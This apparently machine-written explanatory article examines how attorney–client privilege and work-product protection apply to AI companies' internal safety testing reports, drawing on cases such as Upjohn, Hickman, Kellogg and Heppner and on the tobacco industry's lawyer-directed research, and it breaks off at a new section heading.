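# Legal privilege over internal AI risk assessments and its effect on accountability

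## What legal privilege protects and what it leaves open

Legal privilege allows a person or company to withhold certain communications and documents from people who could otherwise demand to see them. In the United States, the term usually covers two protections. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because of an actual or expected lawsuit, though an opponent who shows enough need can sometimes overcome it. Corporations, including those that build AI, can claim both.

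Suppose testers at an AI company find, shortly before a release, that the new model can break into the kind of computer system hospitals run on. They write a report and attach the test logs. A manager worried about lawsuits proposes sending the report through the legal department, stamping it "privileged and confidential", and copying a lawyer on every later email about it. If the model goes on to cause harm, hospitals may sue, a state attorney general may investigate, and a congressional committee may want to know what the company knew and when. The manager's plan would keep some of this material from them but not all of it, depending mostly on who wrote each document, for whom, and why.

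### The two protections and the reasons for them

Federal courts in New York apply attorney–client privilege to a communication only if it meets three requirements: it is between a client and their attorney, they intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) restated these requirements in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a securities-fraud prosecution. Courts read them narrowly because every successful claim removes relevant evidence from a case.

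The U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) addresses how the elements of privilege apply to a company, which can only speak through its employees. In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel and outside lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed them, along with about 33 other officers and employees. The company reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. An appeals court held that the privilege covered only communications with the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice.

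The Supreme Court rejected that limit. It reasoned that junior and middle-ranking employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened, so a lawyer who cannot speak to them in confidence cannot advise the company properly. The justices pointed to several features of the interviews: employees spoke to company lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about matters within their own jobs, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and the company kept the answers confidential. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer's answers to the company's lawyer can be as privileged as the chief executive's. But the Court declined to turn the features of these interviews into a general rule, and Chief Justice Burger, who agreed with the result, complained that companies needed one to predict which conversations would stay private.

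Work-product protection has a different origin, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). In February 1943 the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River and five of its nine crew members drowned. The owners' lawyer, Samuel Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the survivors and made notes of talks with other witnesses. The representative of one of the dead men sued and asked for exact copies of everything. A trial court ordered Fortenbaugh and his clients to comply and, when they refused, ordered them jailed for contempt. The Supreme Court agreed with the plaintiff that attorney–client privilege did not cover the material, because it does not extend to what a lawyer learns from a witness while preparing for a suit. But the justices still protected the material, reasoning that a lawyer needs some privacy to sift facts and plan a case, and that if opponents could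 have the results on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten."

The protection was never absolute. The Court allowed that an opponent might obtain written material where essential facts lay hidden in a lawyer's file, or where witnesses had become unavailable or hard to reach. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Upjohn*, later wrote this into a two-level scheme:

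- An opponent can get documents prepared in anticipation of litigation by showing a substantial need for them and an inability to obtain the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.
- Even then, the judge must guard against disclosure of a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories.

A lawyer's notes of what a witness said fall close to the second level, because they reveal what the lawyer thought important enough to write down. The *Upjohn* Court said that compelling disclosure of such notes would require a far stronger showing than the IRS had made.

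Courts disagree about who must prepare material for work-product protection to apply. The rule's text covers documents prepared by or for the party itself or its lawyers, consultants, insurers and agents. Rakoff nonetheless held that the protection requires work done by counsel or at counsel's behest, and openly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision from the same federal district. Arnold & Porter's *Artificial Intelligence, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) describes two more generous rulings from 2026, in which trial judges in Michigan and Colorado let plaintiffs without lawyers claim the protection for material they had produced with AI tools. The disagreement would matter at an AI company if engineers wrote up an incident on their own initiative because they expected someone to sue.

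*In re Grand Jury* (2022), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restates the usual "because of" test. A court looks at all the circumstances and protects a document, whoever wrote it, only if the author created it because of anticipated litigation and would not have created it in substantially similar form otherwise. The report on the hospital systems may not meet this test, because a company that tests every model before release would have produced much the same report with no lawsuit in prospect.

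### Facts, existing documents and labels

Stamping the report "privileged and confidential" does little to protect it. The label shows only that the company wants to claim privilege, and a judge ruling on that claim will check whether the report meets the legal elements of privilege. A company also need not use "magic words" with its employees to gain the privilege, as Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), a decision on a defence contractor's internal investigation.

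The privilege also never covers facts. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted an earlier judge's rule that nobody can make a client reveal what they told their lawyer, but the client cannot refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because they also told it to the lawyer. The IRS was free to question Upjohn's employees directly, and had interviewed about 25 of them by the time of the decision. Similarly, a hospital's lawyer could question the AI company's testers under oath about whether the model broke into the system, and they would have to answer.

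People sometimes read too much into *Upjohn*'s statement that privilege does not protect the underlying facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on that statement when she sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The statement allows an opponent to ask about the events, but not to obtain the lawyer's record of conversations about them.

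A further rule works against the manager's plan for the report itself, which the testers finished before any lawyer saw it. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), taxpayers under investigation had obtained their accountants' papers and passed them to their lawyers, who refused to produce them when the IRS issued a summons for the papers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if the government could have obtained an existing document from the client, it can obtain the same document from the lawyer, even if the client handed it over to get better legal advice.

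*Heppner*, a recent example, is the first ruling of its kind on an AI chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He used the public version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare reports on possible defence strategy, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not an attorney, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass user data to third parties, including regulators, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use the tool. He also held that sending the documents to counsel afterwards did not "alchemically" change them into privileged communications.

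Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent, whose communications the privilege can cover. The manager's plan therefore has more promise for work that lawyers direct, but sending the first report through the legal department does not make it privileged. An email asking a lawyer whether the company may lawfully release the model is privileged, as is the lawyer's answer. A new round of tests that the lawyers commission in order to give that answer is a much harder case.

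Copying a lawyer on an email thread also protects less than many employees assume. Vinson & Elkins' *Review of Attorney-Client Privilege, Work Product Doctrine, and the Crime-Fraud Exception* describes *La Liberte v. Reid*, a defamation suit in which a New York federal court ordered production of emails that forwarded attachments without substantive comment. The firm adds that communications with an in-house lawyer acting as a business adviser or lobbyist are not privileged.

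### Documents with two purposes

Tests that lawyers commission are hard to classify because the company usually wants both to get legal advice and to find out whether its product is safe to sell. Lawyers call the result a dual-purpose document, and American appeals courts disagree on how to treat it.

The Ninth Circuit asks whether giving or getting legal advice was *the* primary purpose of a communication. In its case, a grand jury demanded documents from a company and a law firm, both unnamed, which withheld papers that mixed legal advice with tax work. They argued that the court should borrow the looser "because of" test from work-product law, so that the privilege would cover anything written because of a need for legal advice. The court refused. It reasoned that work-product protection exists to keep litigation fair between adversaries, while attorney–client privilege exists to encourage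 candid talk with lawyers on any legal matter. It added that the looser test would give companies an incentive "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

The federal appeals court in Washington had already adopted a more generous version of the test in *Kellogg*. Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, alleged that the company and its subcontractors had defrauded the government by inflating costs and taking kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. The trial judge read them and ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that defence regulations and company policy required the investigation and that KBR would have carried it out even without wanting legal advice. The appeals court reversed. Judge Kavanaugh wrote for the three-judge panel that it can be impossible to find a single primary purpose when a communication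 has both a legal and a business one. Privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes".

Several other points in *Kellogg* help companies keep an investigation private. The privilege applied even though a regulation required the investigation and KBR consulted no outside law firm. Many of the interviewers were not lawyers, but the privilege still applied because the company's own law department directed them. Similarly, if a safety law required an AI company to review a dangerous test result, engineers could question colleagues under a lawyer's direction, and the company would have a plausible claim to privilege over the interviews.

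How much the two approaches differ in practice is disputed. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in Kavanaugh's reasoning but left open whether to adopt it, and thought it would change the outcome only in truly close cases, where the legal purpose is just as significant as the other one. This may understate the difference. A safety test commissioned by counsel before a release could easily be such a case, since the decision to ship the product and the company's ability to defend that decision both depend on the result. The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the question and heard argument on 9 January 2023, but dropped the case two weeks later in a one-sentence order, *In re Grand Jury* (2023). The disagreement therefore remains unresolved, though Proskauer's *Privilege Planning in the New Era* credits the Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy* (2025) with new guidance on protecting such material.

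### How opponents challenge a claim

During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it in a way that lets others assess the claim. This requirement comes from Rule 26(b)(5)(A), as quoted in Reed Smith's *It has been a privilege*. Parties usually meet it with a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents and the ground for withholding each. The rules do not require a log, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) points out, but since 1 December 2025 they have required the parties to discuss at the start of discovery how they will describe their claims. Heppner's lawyers listed the Claude documents in a log, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge had ruled.

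A privilege log shows that a document exists and roughly what it is, but rarely whether that description is fair. A judge can check by reading the document privately, which lawyers call in camera review. In *La Liberte*, the plaintiff alleged that NBCUniversal's lawyers had schemed to destroy data about the posts. The judge read the disputed communications and, according to Vinson & Elkins, found no factual support for the allegation. Private review does not guarantee a correct ruling. The trial judge in *Kellogg* had read KBR's papers before making the ruling that the D.C. Circuit overturned.

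Companies can also waive privilege, most often by disclosing the privileged material to an outsider. Rakoff held that even if Heppner had typed his lawyers' privileged advice into Claude, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic. An AI company that forwards its lawyers' memo to an outside testing firm runs a similar risk, unless the firm is working as the lawyers' agent. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In the Michigan case that Arnold & Porter discuss, the judge held that a party waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it into an adversary's hands.

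A party can also waive privilege by relying on legal advice in court, because it would be unfair to use the favourable parts of a conversation and withhold the rest. Barko made a version of this argument after losing the first appeal, and KBR went back to the D.C. Circuit. Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again* (2015) reports that the court sided with KBR again, and that the decision makes it much harder to argue that any mention of an internal investigation in litigation waives the privilege.

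A party that hands over a privileged document by mistake can often demand it back, a step known as clawback. EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) notes that judges may write the parties' clawback agreements into the case schedule, including agreements under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which limits when disclosure waives privilege.

The crime-fraud exception removes protection from communications that further a crime or fraud. A party challenging the privilege must show probable cause to believe both that someone committed the crime or fraud and that the communications furthered it. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, a 2021 case cited by Vinson & Elkins, a court applied the exception to a former employee's conversations with her own attorneys because she used them to try to get those attorneys to give false statements to the Securities and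 Exchange Commission. A challenger who has not seen the documents can struggle to prove what is in them, so the Supreme Court set a lower bar for in camera review in *United States v. Zolin* (1989). A judge may review the documents privately, but does not have to, if the challenger presents enough facts to support a reasonable person's good-faith belief that the review may reveal evidence that the exception applies.

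Consulting a lawyer about something dangerous does not trigger the exception. Asking whether the AI company may release the model despite the hospital finding is an ordinary request for advice, but the exception can apply if the company asks for help telling a regulator that no such finding exists. Many disputes fall between these two cases, and judges have disagreed over Meta's documents about its research on teenagers.

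### Whom a valid claim holds back

A valid privilege claim restricts private plaintiffs first, because discovery rules exclude privileged material. The law that defines the privilege depends on the suit. When a federal court hears a case only because the parties come from different states, it applies state law to attorney–client privilege and federal law to work product, according to Vinson & Elkins. Courts in two lawsuits over the same model could therefore apply different privilege rules to the same safety report.

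Privilege generally holds against government investigators too, as it did against the IRS in *Upjohn*. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) describes privileged material as presumptively off-limits to federal and state authorities, which would include a state attorney general. Officials can still continue an investigation by interviewing employees and collecting ordinary business records.

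Congress claims to be an exception. Its committees have long maintained that their power to investigate comes from the Constitution and that judge-made privileges do not limit it. The House rejected a proposal to bind itself to attorney–client privilege in 1857, and the rules of several current committees let the chair decide whether to recognise the privilege. King & Spalding report that in practice committees usually honour a claim or negotiate around it.

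The most recent judicial statement came on 21 July 2026, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of Peter Navarro, a former White House aide, for contempt of Congress. Navarro had refused to give documents or testimony to the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol, citing executive privilege, which protects presidential communications. Judge Patricia Millett (2026), writing for the court in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro*, quoted a 2020 Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Mazars*, when setting out the law. The quoted passage states that recipients of congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges". *Mazars* specifically mentions attorney–client privilege, which is a common-law privilege.

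Lawyers disagree about how much that sentence establishes. Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) reads the decision as reaffirming that common-law privileges apply to Congress. King & Spalding are more cautious, and their reading seems better. Neither *Navarro* nor *Mazars* was decided on attorney–client privilege, so the remarks do not bind later courts, and neither opinion addressed Congress's contrary view. A New York federal court in *Bragg v. Jordan* (2023) took *Mazars* to mean only that a witness may raise a privilege before a committee, which may then overrule it. No federal appeals court has settled the point. *Navarro* does establish that a mistaken belief in executive privilege does not excuse ignoring a subpoena, and an AI company that received one would be unwise to offer no response beyond a general reference to its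 lawyers.

The public cannot demand a private company's papers. It depends on what comes out through lawsuits, hearings and regulators, so a privilege that keeps a document from a plaintiff usually keeps it from newspapers and researchers too. The company remains free to publish the document. It may also want to show it to a regulator without losing the privilege against everyone else, but only some laws permit this selective waiver.

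### Other kinds of secrecy

Companies also keep safety findings private by several other means, which people often confuse with privilege. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, such as a method of training a model. A court can still order its disclosure in a lawsuit, usually under a protective order that restricts who may see it and how. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the Colorado case on AI-assisted work product, the judge ordered the parties to process confidential material only through business-grade AI accounts, according to Arnold & Porter. The opponent received the information but had to handle it carefully, whereas a party can withhold a privileged document entirely.

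A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that binds the people who sign it, but it does not by itself allow anyone to refuse a court's order to testify. In KBR's investigation, employees signed confidentiality agreements and needed the general counsel's permission to discuss their interviews, while the company separately claimed privilege over the records. If the privilege claim had failed, the agreements would not have protected the documents from disclosure.

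A judge can seal a document in the court's file, which keeps it from the public even if the parties have read it. The document need not be privileged. The Ninth Circuit sealed part of its own reasoning in *In re Grand Jury*, publishing its ruling on dual-purpose documents but resolving the remaining issues in a sealed decision. A safety report can therefore be produced in discovery and used in a case without anyone outside the case seeing it.

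### Candour and concealment

The case for letting companies claim privilege over investigations of their own products rests on candour. Employees who fear that their words will reappear in a lawsuit will say less to lawyers, who will then give worse advice about how to obey the law. In *Upjohn* the U.S. Supreme Court said that the depth and quality of investigations would suffer without privilege, even if companies still carried them out. It rejected the government's argument that the threat of liability already gives companies enough reason to consult lawyers. Kavanaugh thought the danger was greatest where the law requires companies to investigate themselves, because a narrow privilege would leave those investigations unprotected. On this view, the engineer who found the hospital problem will write a franker account for a lawyer than for a file that plaintiffs can obtain.

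The objection to privilege is that the same rule lets a company learn of a hazard and withhold the best evidence that it knew. The plaintiff in *Hickman* warned that corporate defendants could draw "a dark veil of secrecy" over the facts by having large staffs of lawyers and claim agents collect them. The appeals court in *Upjohn* feared a "zone of silence" and thought a broad privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. Both problems can arise without anyone lying, if lawyers take over work that safety staff used to do.

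Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court argued in *Upjohn* that the privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the communication had never taken place. That is right if employees would otherwise have kept quiet. But if the company would have run the test and written the report anyway, moving the work under a lawyer's direction deprives the opponent of a document it would have had.

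It also matters whether outsiders can learn the facts some other way. The plaintiff in the tug case could speak to the survivors and read their testimony from a public hearing. A hospital suing an AI company could question the testers, but it might have no access to the version of the model they tested, and an engineer's memory of a long technical experiment is a poor substitute for the write-up. If the write-up is work product, the hospital can argue substantial need to obtain it, but attorney–client privilege has no such exception.

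## Tobacco research placed under lawyers' control

From the 1960s, American cigarette companies put much of their research on smoking and health under lawyers' direction and claimed privilege over the records. Judges and court officials examined those claims in three major lawsuits between 1991 and 2006. They reached different conclusions about the same kind of document, mainly because they disagreed about whether the research was part of the companies' legal defence or part of a manufacturer's ordinary duty to study its product.

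The arrangement grew out of a public promise. In the early 1950s, as studies began to link smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 peer-reviewed article, describes how Hill persuaded them to support science and use it to sow doubt rather than shun it. In January 1954 most of the major companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers, pledging to aid research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up a joint body to fund this research, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

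### How lawyers chose and held the research

The Council's main programme gave grants to outside scientists on the advice of a Scientific Advisory Board drawn from universities and medical schools. The programme paid about $282 million to some 1,100 scientists between 1954 and 1996, according to Mark Gehan's *Report of Special Master* (1997). A Minnesota judge had appointed Gehan as special master to examine part of a case and recommend a ruling.

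Lawyers set up a second programme alongside the grants. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Judge Aldisert recounted in *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc* (1992) that the companies' lawyers then advised them to fund studies that would help in future lawsuits. The Council administered these "special projects" from about 1966 until 1990.

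Each project began with the companies' litigation lawyers, who met as a Committee of Counsel. They judged whether a proposed study would be useful in court, in Congress, before regulators or in public relations. The Council's scientific director had to confirm the study's scientific merit, but the Advisory Board did not review it. The Council paid for it from a separate budget, and the lawyers later decided whether to continue the funding. Researchers were free to publish, with an acknowledgement that the work was a "Special Project" of the Council. Gehan thought hardly anyone outside the industry would realize from that wording that the supposedly neutral board had played no part.

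A proposal that the director turned down could still go ahead. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a document from the cigarette maker Liggett explaining that a study the director did not like became a "lawyers' special project". Ciresi and colleagues, who represented the plaintiffs in Minnesota, say that these projects contained research that might incriminate smoking and that the companies never meant to publish. The document does not establish this, since a director could also dislike a proposal because it was poor science. Gehan found that the lawyers had picked the Council's own special projects because they seemed likely to produce favourable results, and he saw no evidence that the companies claimed privilege over the results. They did withhold the lawyers' correspondence about which studies to fund and why.

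Some people inside the industry disliked the lawyers' influence. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the Advisory Board, suggested the name "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". A memo from the same year in the files of Lorillard, another manufacturer, complained that the business side had again "abdicated" the direction of research to the lawyers. But Sommers testified ten years later that he would have resigned if he had seen the companies take part in approving grants. His complaint may have concerned only the Council lawyers' review of grant proposals on nicotine and the nervous system, which ran from 1978 to 1982. A Council lawyer and a former Council scientist both stated that the lawyers' advice on these proposals concerned competition law.

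Company lawyers could gain a claim of privilege over research simply by receiving it. In November 1979 Kendrick Wells, corporate counsel at Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo outlining a plan for handling scientific papers from its affiliate British American Tobacco (BAT). BAT would send the papers without trying to separate those connected with lawsuits from the rest. Gehan cited the memo as an apparent attempt to create privileges.

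R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by one of its scientists, Frank Colby, arguing that he wrote them as a consultant to the legal department. Asked under oath whether he had really done the analysis for the whole company, Colby answered that it "was channeled through the lawyers". The company also withheld a 1955 report by another of its scientists, Alan Rodgman. Its privilege log described the report as confidential information that a scientist had prepared at the legal department's request, to help lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue". The title page read "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" and gave no sign that Rodgman had written it for a lawyer. Ciresi and colleagues say that the Rodgman reports contain no legal analysis, which an opponent who saw only the log entry could not have known.

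Lawyers also influenced what scientists wrote down. R.J. Reynolds's outside law firm later prepared a memorandum on the company's research, and the company withheld the memorandum as privileged until 1998. It covers a 1953 survey by company scientist Claude Teague, who had been surprised by how many published studies "indicted" smoking. Teague recalled that the law department advised against circulating the survey, and he believed that the general counsel had advised collecting and destroying the copies, though some survived. In the mid-1960s, the chemist Jim Fredrickson was identifying nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens, in cigarette smoke. He was told to leave the work in his laboratory notebooks and not to prepare a final report. The law firm attributed such episodes to the law department or to research managers. Even a plaintiff who defeated every privilege claim could not have obtained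 a final report on Fredrickson's work, because none existed.

Later studies of the industry's documents found similar arrangements abroad. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a peer-reviewed study from 2008, calls the critical role of lawyers in the industry's manipulation of science "well established". It describes a Philip Morris scientist who reported on his contacts with Thai researchers to Tony Andrade, a Shook, Hardy & Bacon lawyer seconded to the company's legal department in Switzerland. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the industry paid its consultant scientists in the region through another law firm, Covington & Burling.

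### Haines v. Liggett

Susan Haines sued several cigarette companies on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years. In July 1988 she asked for documents about the special projects. The companies said they handed over more than 2,000, including the research proposals and results. They withheld about 1,500 more as privileged.

Two officials of the federal court in New Jersey examined the claims. Joel Pisano, a special master, considered only whether the documents met the ordinary requirements for protection, and in May 1991 he concluded that all but eight did. In his view, the companies had run the projects chiefly to develop evidence for existing and expected lawsuits. Because the documents recorded their lawyers' strategy, he considered them opinion work product, the kind that is hardest for opponents to obtain. Magistrate Judge Hedges, a junior judge who handled preliminary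 disputes, separately decided that Haines had not shown enough to invoke the crime-fraud exception.

The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, reversed Hedges in February 1992. Sarokin had presided over an earlier smoker's case, *Cipollone v. Liggett*, and had asked the parties for excerpts from its record. He opened his opinion by suggesting that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". He found prima facie evidence (enough to support a finding if believed) that the companies were engaged in a continuing fraud and had used lawyers to further it through the special projects. In a passage published by PBS, he wrote that a jury might reasonably see the promise of independent research as "nothing but a public relations ploy". He also quoted from five of the disputed documents.

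Seven months later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Under the Federal Magistrate Act, Sarokin could overturn Hedges's decision only if it was contrary to law or clearly wrong on the evidence Hedges had seen. But Sarokin had relied partly on *Cipollone* material that Hedges never saw. Aldisert, writing for the court, added that a company has an absolute right to present testimony and argument before a judge lifts its privilege, and that Sarokin should have kept the documents' contents secret until all appeals were over. The court also moved the case to another judge, because Sarokin's opening remarks addressed the question the jury would have to decide, which damaged the appearance of impartiality.

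The Third Circuit approved Sarokin's account of how much evidence a challenger must produce, but did not decide whether the companies had committed fraud. A new judge could have reached the same result as Sarokin on a proper record, but none did. According to Ciresi and colleagues, the plaintiff's law firm, worn out by the companies' delaying tactics, asked to withdraw before anyone had resolved the privilege claims.

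### Minnesota's review by category

The State of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994. The defendants eventually produced about 35 million pages and claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. Magistrate Judge Boyle (1996) had privately reviewed all 123 disputed documents in *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc*, a New York smoker's case over the special projects. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick in Minnesota could not review every disputed document. He calculated that even 150,000 documents, at five minutes each, would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one lawyer's working time.

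In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the plaintiffs had made a prima facie case for the crime-fraud exception. He reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty, regardless of any lawsuit, to stay informed about its product's hazards and warn customers. He also thought it wrong for the companies to use favourable health research in their advertising while claiming privilege for research that might be unfavourable. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

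Fitzpatrick then had the documents sorted into twelve subject categories, which the plaintiffs proposed because the companies declined to offer any. Gehan was to read a sample from each category and recommend a ruling for the whole category. He started with about 2,000 documents from Liggett, which had settled with the state and given up its own privilege claims. The other companies could still object, because Gehan held that no single company could waive a privilege shared by all members of a joint defence.

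Some of his samples were very small. He selected nine of the 187 documents in Liggett's scientific research category and could find only eight. Six were cover letters that passed scientific information from Liggett's research bureau to its general counsel. He saw no client asking for legal advice or lawyer giving it, and recommended rejecting the privilege claim for the entire category.

For the special projects, Gehan relied on the crime-fraud exception. He required the plaintiffs to show that fraud was more likely than not, a stricter standard than the probable cause many courts apply. But he defined fraud broadly, to include failing to research a product's safety properly and failing to warn customers of bad results. He drew partly on a Minnesota consumer law that does not require proof that anyone was misled. He concluded that the exception applied because lawyers had controlled all the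 joint research outside the grant programme while the companies kept assuring the public that nobody had proved any harm. A court in a state with a narrower definition of fraud might well decide differently.

Fitzpatrick accepted the recommendation in December 1997 and ordered the release of 834 Liggett documents. For the other companies' papers, the special master drew a random sample and told the companies in advance which documents were in it, so that they could defend each privilege claim. They promptly withdrew many of those claims. The special master kept the documents in the sample because removing them would have made the remaining claims look stronger than they were. He said the withdrawals raised a concern that the companies had labelled too much as privileged. The plaintiffs could also pick about 400 more documents.

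In February 1998 he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. Minnesota Daily's *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents* put the total in dispute at more than 240,000, so the companies kept roughly five out of every six. He gave several legal grounds for the release:

- Many documents had never been privileged, because the lawyers had been acting as scientific managers, administrators or publicists.
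- The crime-fraud exception covered others, including those on the special projects.
- The plaintiffs had a substantial need for factual work product, since the companies denied in court that smoking caused disease while withholding research on that very question.

Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation in March. He added that release was also a fitting penalty for "intentional and repeated misuse" of privilege claims.

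The Los Angeles Times' *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents* reports an objection by Robert Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, that neither the courts nor the special master had looked at the documents. He exaggerated, because the special master had read samples, but the method did remove protection from thousands of documents that no court official had read. The Minnesota Court of Appeals held that the companies had challenged the method too late. The state's supreme court called line-by-line review "an impossibility", but expressly declined to decide whether the category method was proper. On 6 April 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to delay the release. The Minnesota rulings show that sampling can resolve a huge number of privilege claims, but they are weak authority for requiring another court to use it.

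### The case for research commissioned by lawyers

The companies argued that a business facing constant lawsuits may have its lawyers commission research and keep their planning private. Smokers' suits had in fact been pending against one or more of the companies continuously since 1954. Pisano accepted the argument almost completely.

Gehan accepted parts of the companies' defence. He found that they had rebutted the charge that the grant programme was a cover for the industry. There was no evidence that the Council had ever stopped a grant recipient from publishing, and some of the research it paid for linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema. The Surgeon General's reports cited more than 250 articles by its grantees. Gehan also found no evidence that the special projects had produced deliberately false publications or that the companies had used them to suppress findings. He upheld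 privilege for lawyers' discussions of pending cases, a database of medical literature built for the defence, and most of the papers on proposed regulation of additives and advertising.

The two special masters disagreed about the lawyers' choice of studies. Pisano considered why the companies had started the special projects, which was litigation, while Gehan considered who would normally do such work. Gehan reasoned that if research directors had selected the safety studies, their papers would have been open to discovery, so giving lawyers the same role should not shield the papers. He could also consider fraud, but Pisano could not. Gehan's reasoning is more convincing for safety research, because a manufacturer needs to know what its product does whether or not anyone sues.

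### Judge Kessler's findings

The federal government brought its own case under RICO, a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard it without a jury, after an order that the Department of Justice dates to July 2002. Her decision, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), carried more weight than the earlier crime-fraud rulings because she made final findings after a full trial.

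Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Judge Kessler's summary, finding 4034. She found that over about fifty years the companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports, to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. She also found that they had abused attorney–client privilege to keep the public from learning the dangers of smoking and to protect the industry in litigation. The finding refers to "different Defendants, at different times", so not every company necessarily did all of these things. The D.C. Circuit upheld her decision in relevant part in 2009.

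Her finding on destruction went further than what the first documents from the Minnesota release showed. In a 1969 memo, R.J. Reynolds' research director offered to remove reports from the files if the company needed this for its defence in lawsuits. The Minnesota Daily noted that nothing presented in court the day the memo appeared suggested anyone had done so.

### The delay and its effects

Rodgman's 1955 report reached an opponent in 1998, 43 years after he wrote it. Privilege explains only part of that delay, because a claim has no effect until someone asks for the document. Smokers' lawyers faced other obstacles, including the cost of fighting the companies and Philip Morris's use of a research laboratory in Germany to store sensitive papers. The special projects give a better measure of the delay privilege caused. Haines asked for those papers in July 1988, and the Minnesota plaintiffs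 obtained papers of the same kind in April 1998, so privilege claims account for a delay of nearly ten years.

The earlier secrecy probably did more harm to smokers' cases. In 1960 a jury in *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds* found for the companies, and the trial judge was sure that the jurors had seen no proof that smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. The appeals court upheld the verdict, saying that a manufacturer does not insure customers "against the unknowable". R.J. Reynolds already had Teague's survey, which stated that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964, such papers contained little about the disease that the public did not already know, and Ciresi and colleagues concede that Rodgman's reports now seem fairly innocuous. The papers were still valuable as proof of what the company had known and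 when.

The industry settled with Minnesota on 8 May 1998, a month after the release and just before the case went to the jury. It agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. The privileged documents do not fully explain the settlement, since the plaintiffs already had millions of other pages and had nearly finished the trial. Congress had also subpoenaed the documents, and a House committee put them on its website on 22 April, according to Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers*.

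*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a national settlement later that year dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, and that Kessler's ruling barred the companies from re-creating it in another form. The settlement and the ruling also require the companies to maintain public websites of documents produced in litigation. *Privileged and Confidential Documents*, from the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, explains the codes that mark the papers still withheld as attorney–client communications, work product or joint-defence material.

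## Hazards that DuPont and General Motors had a duty to report

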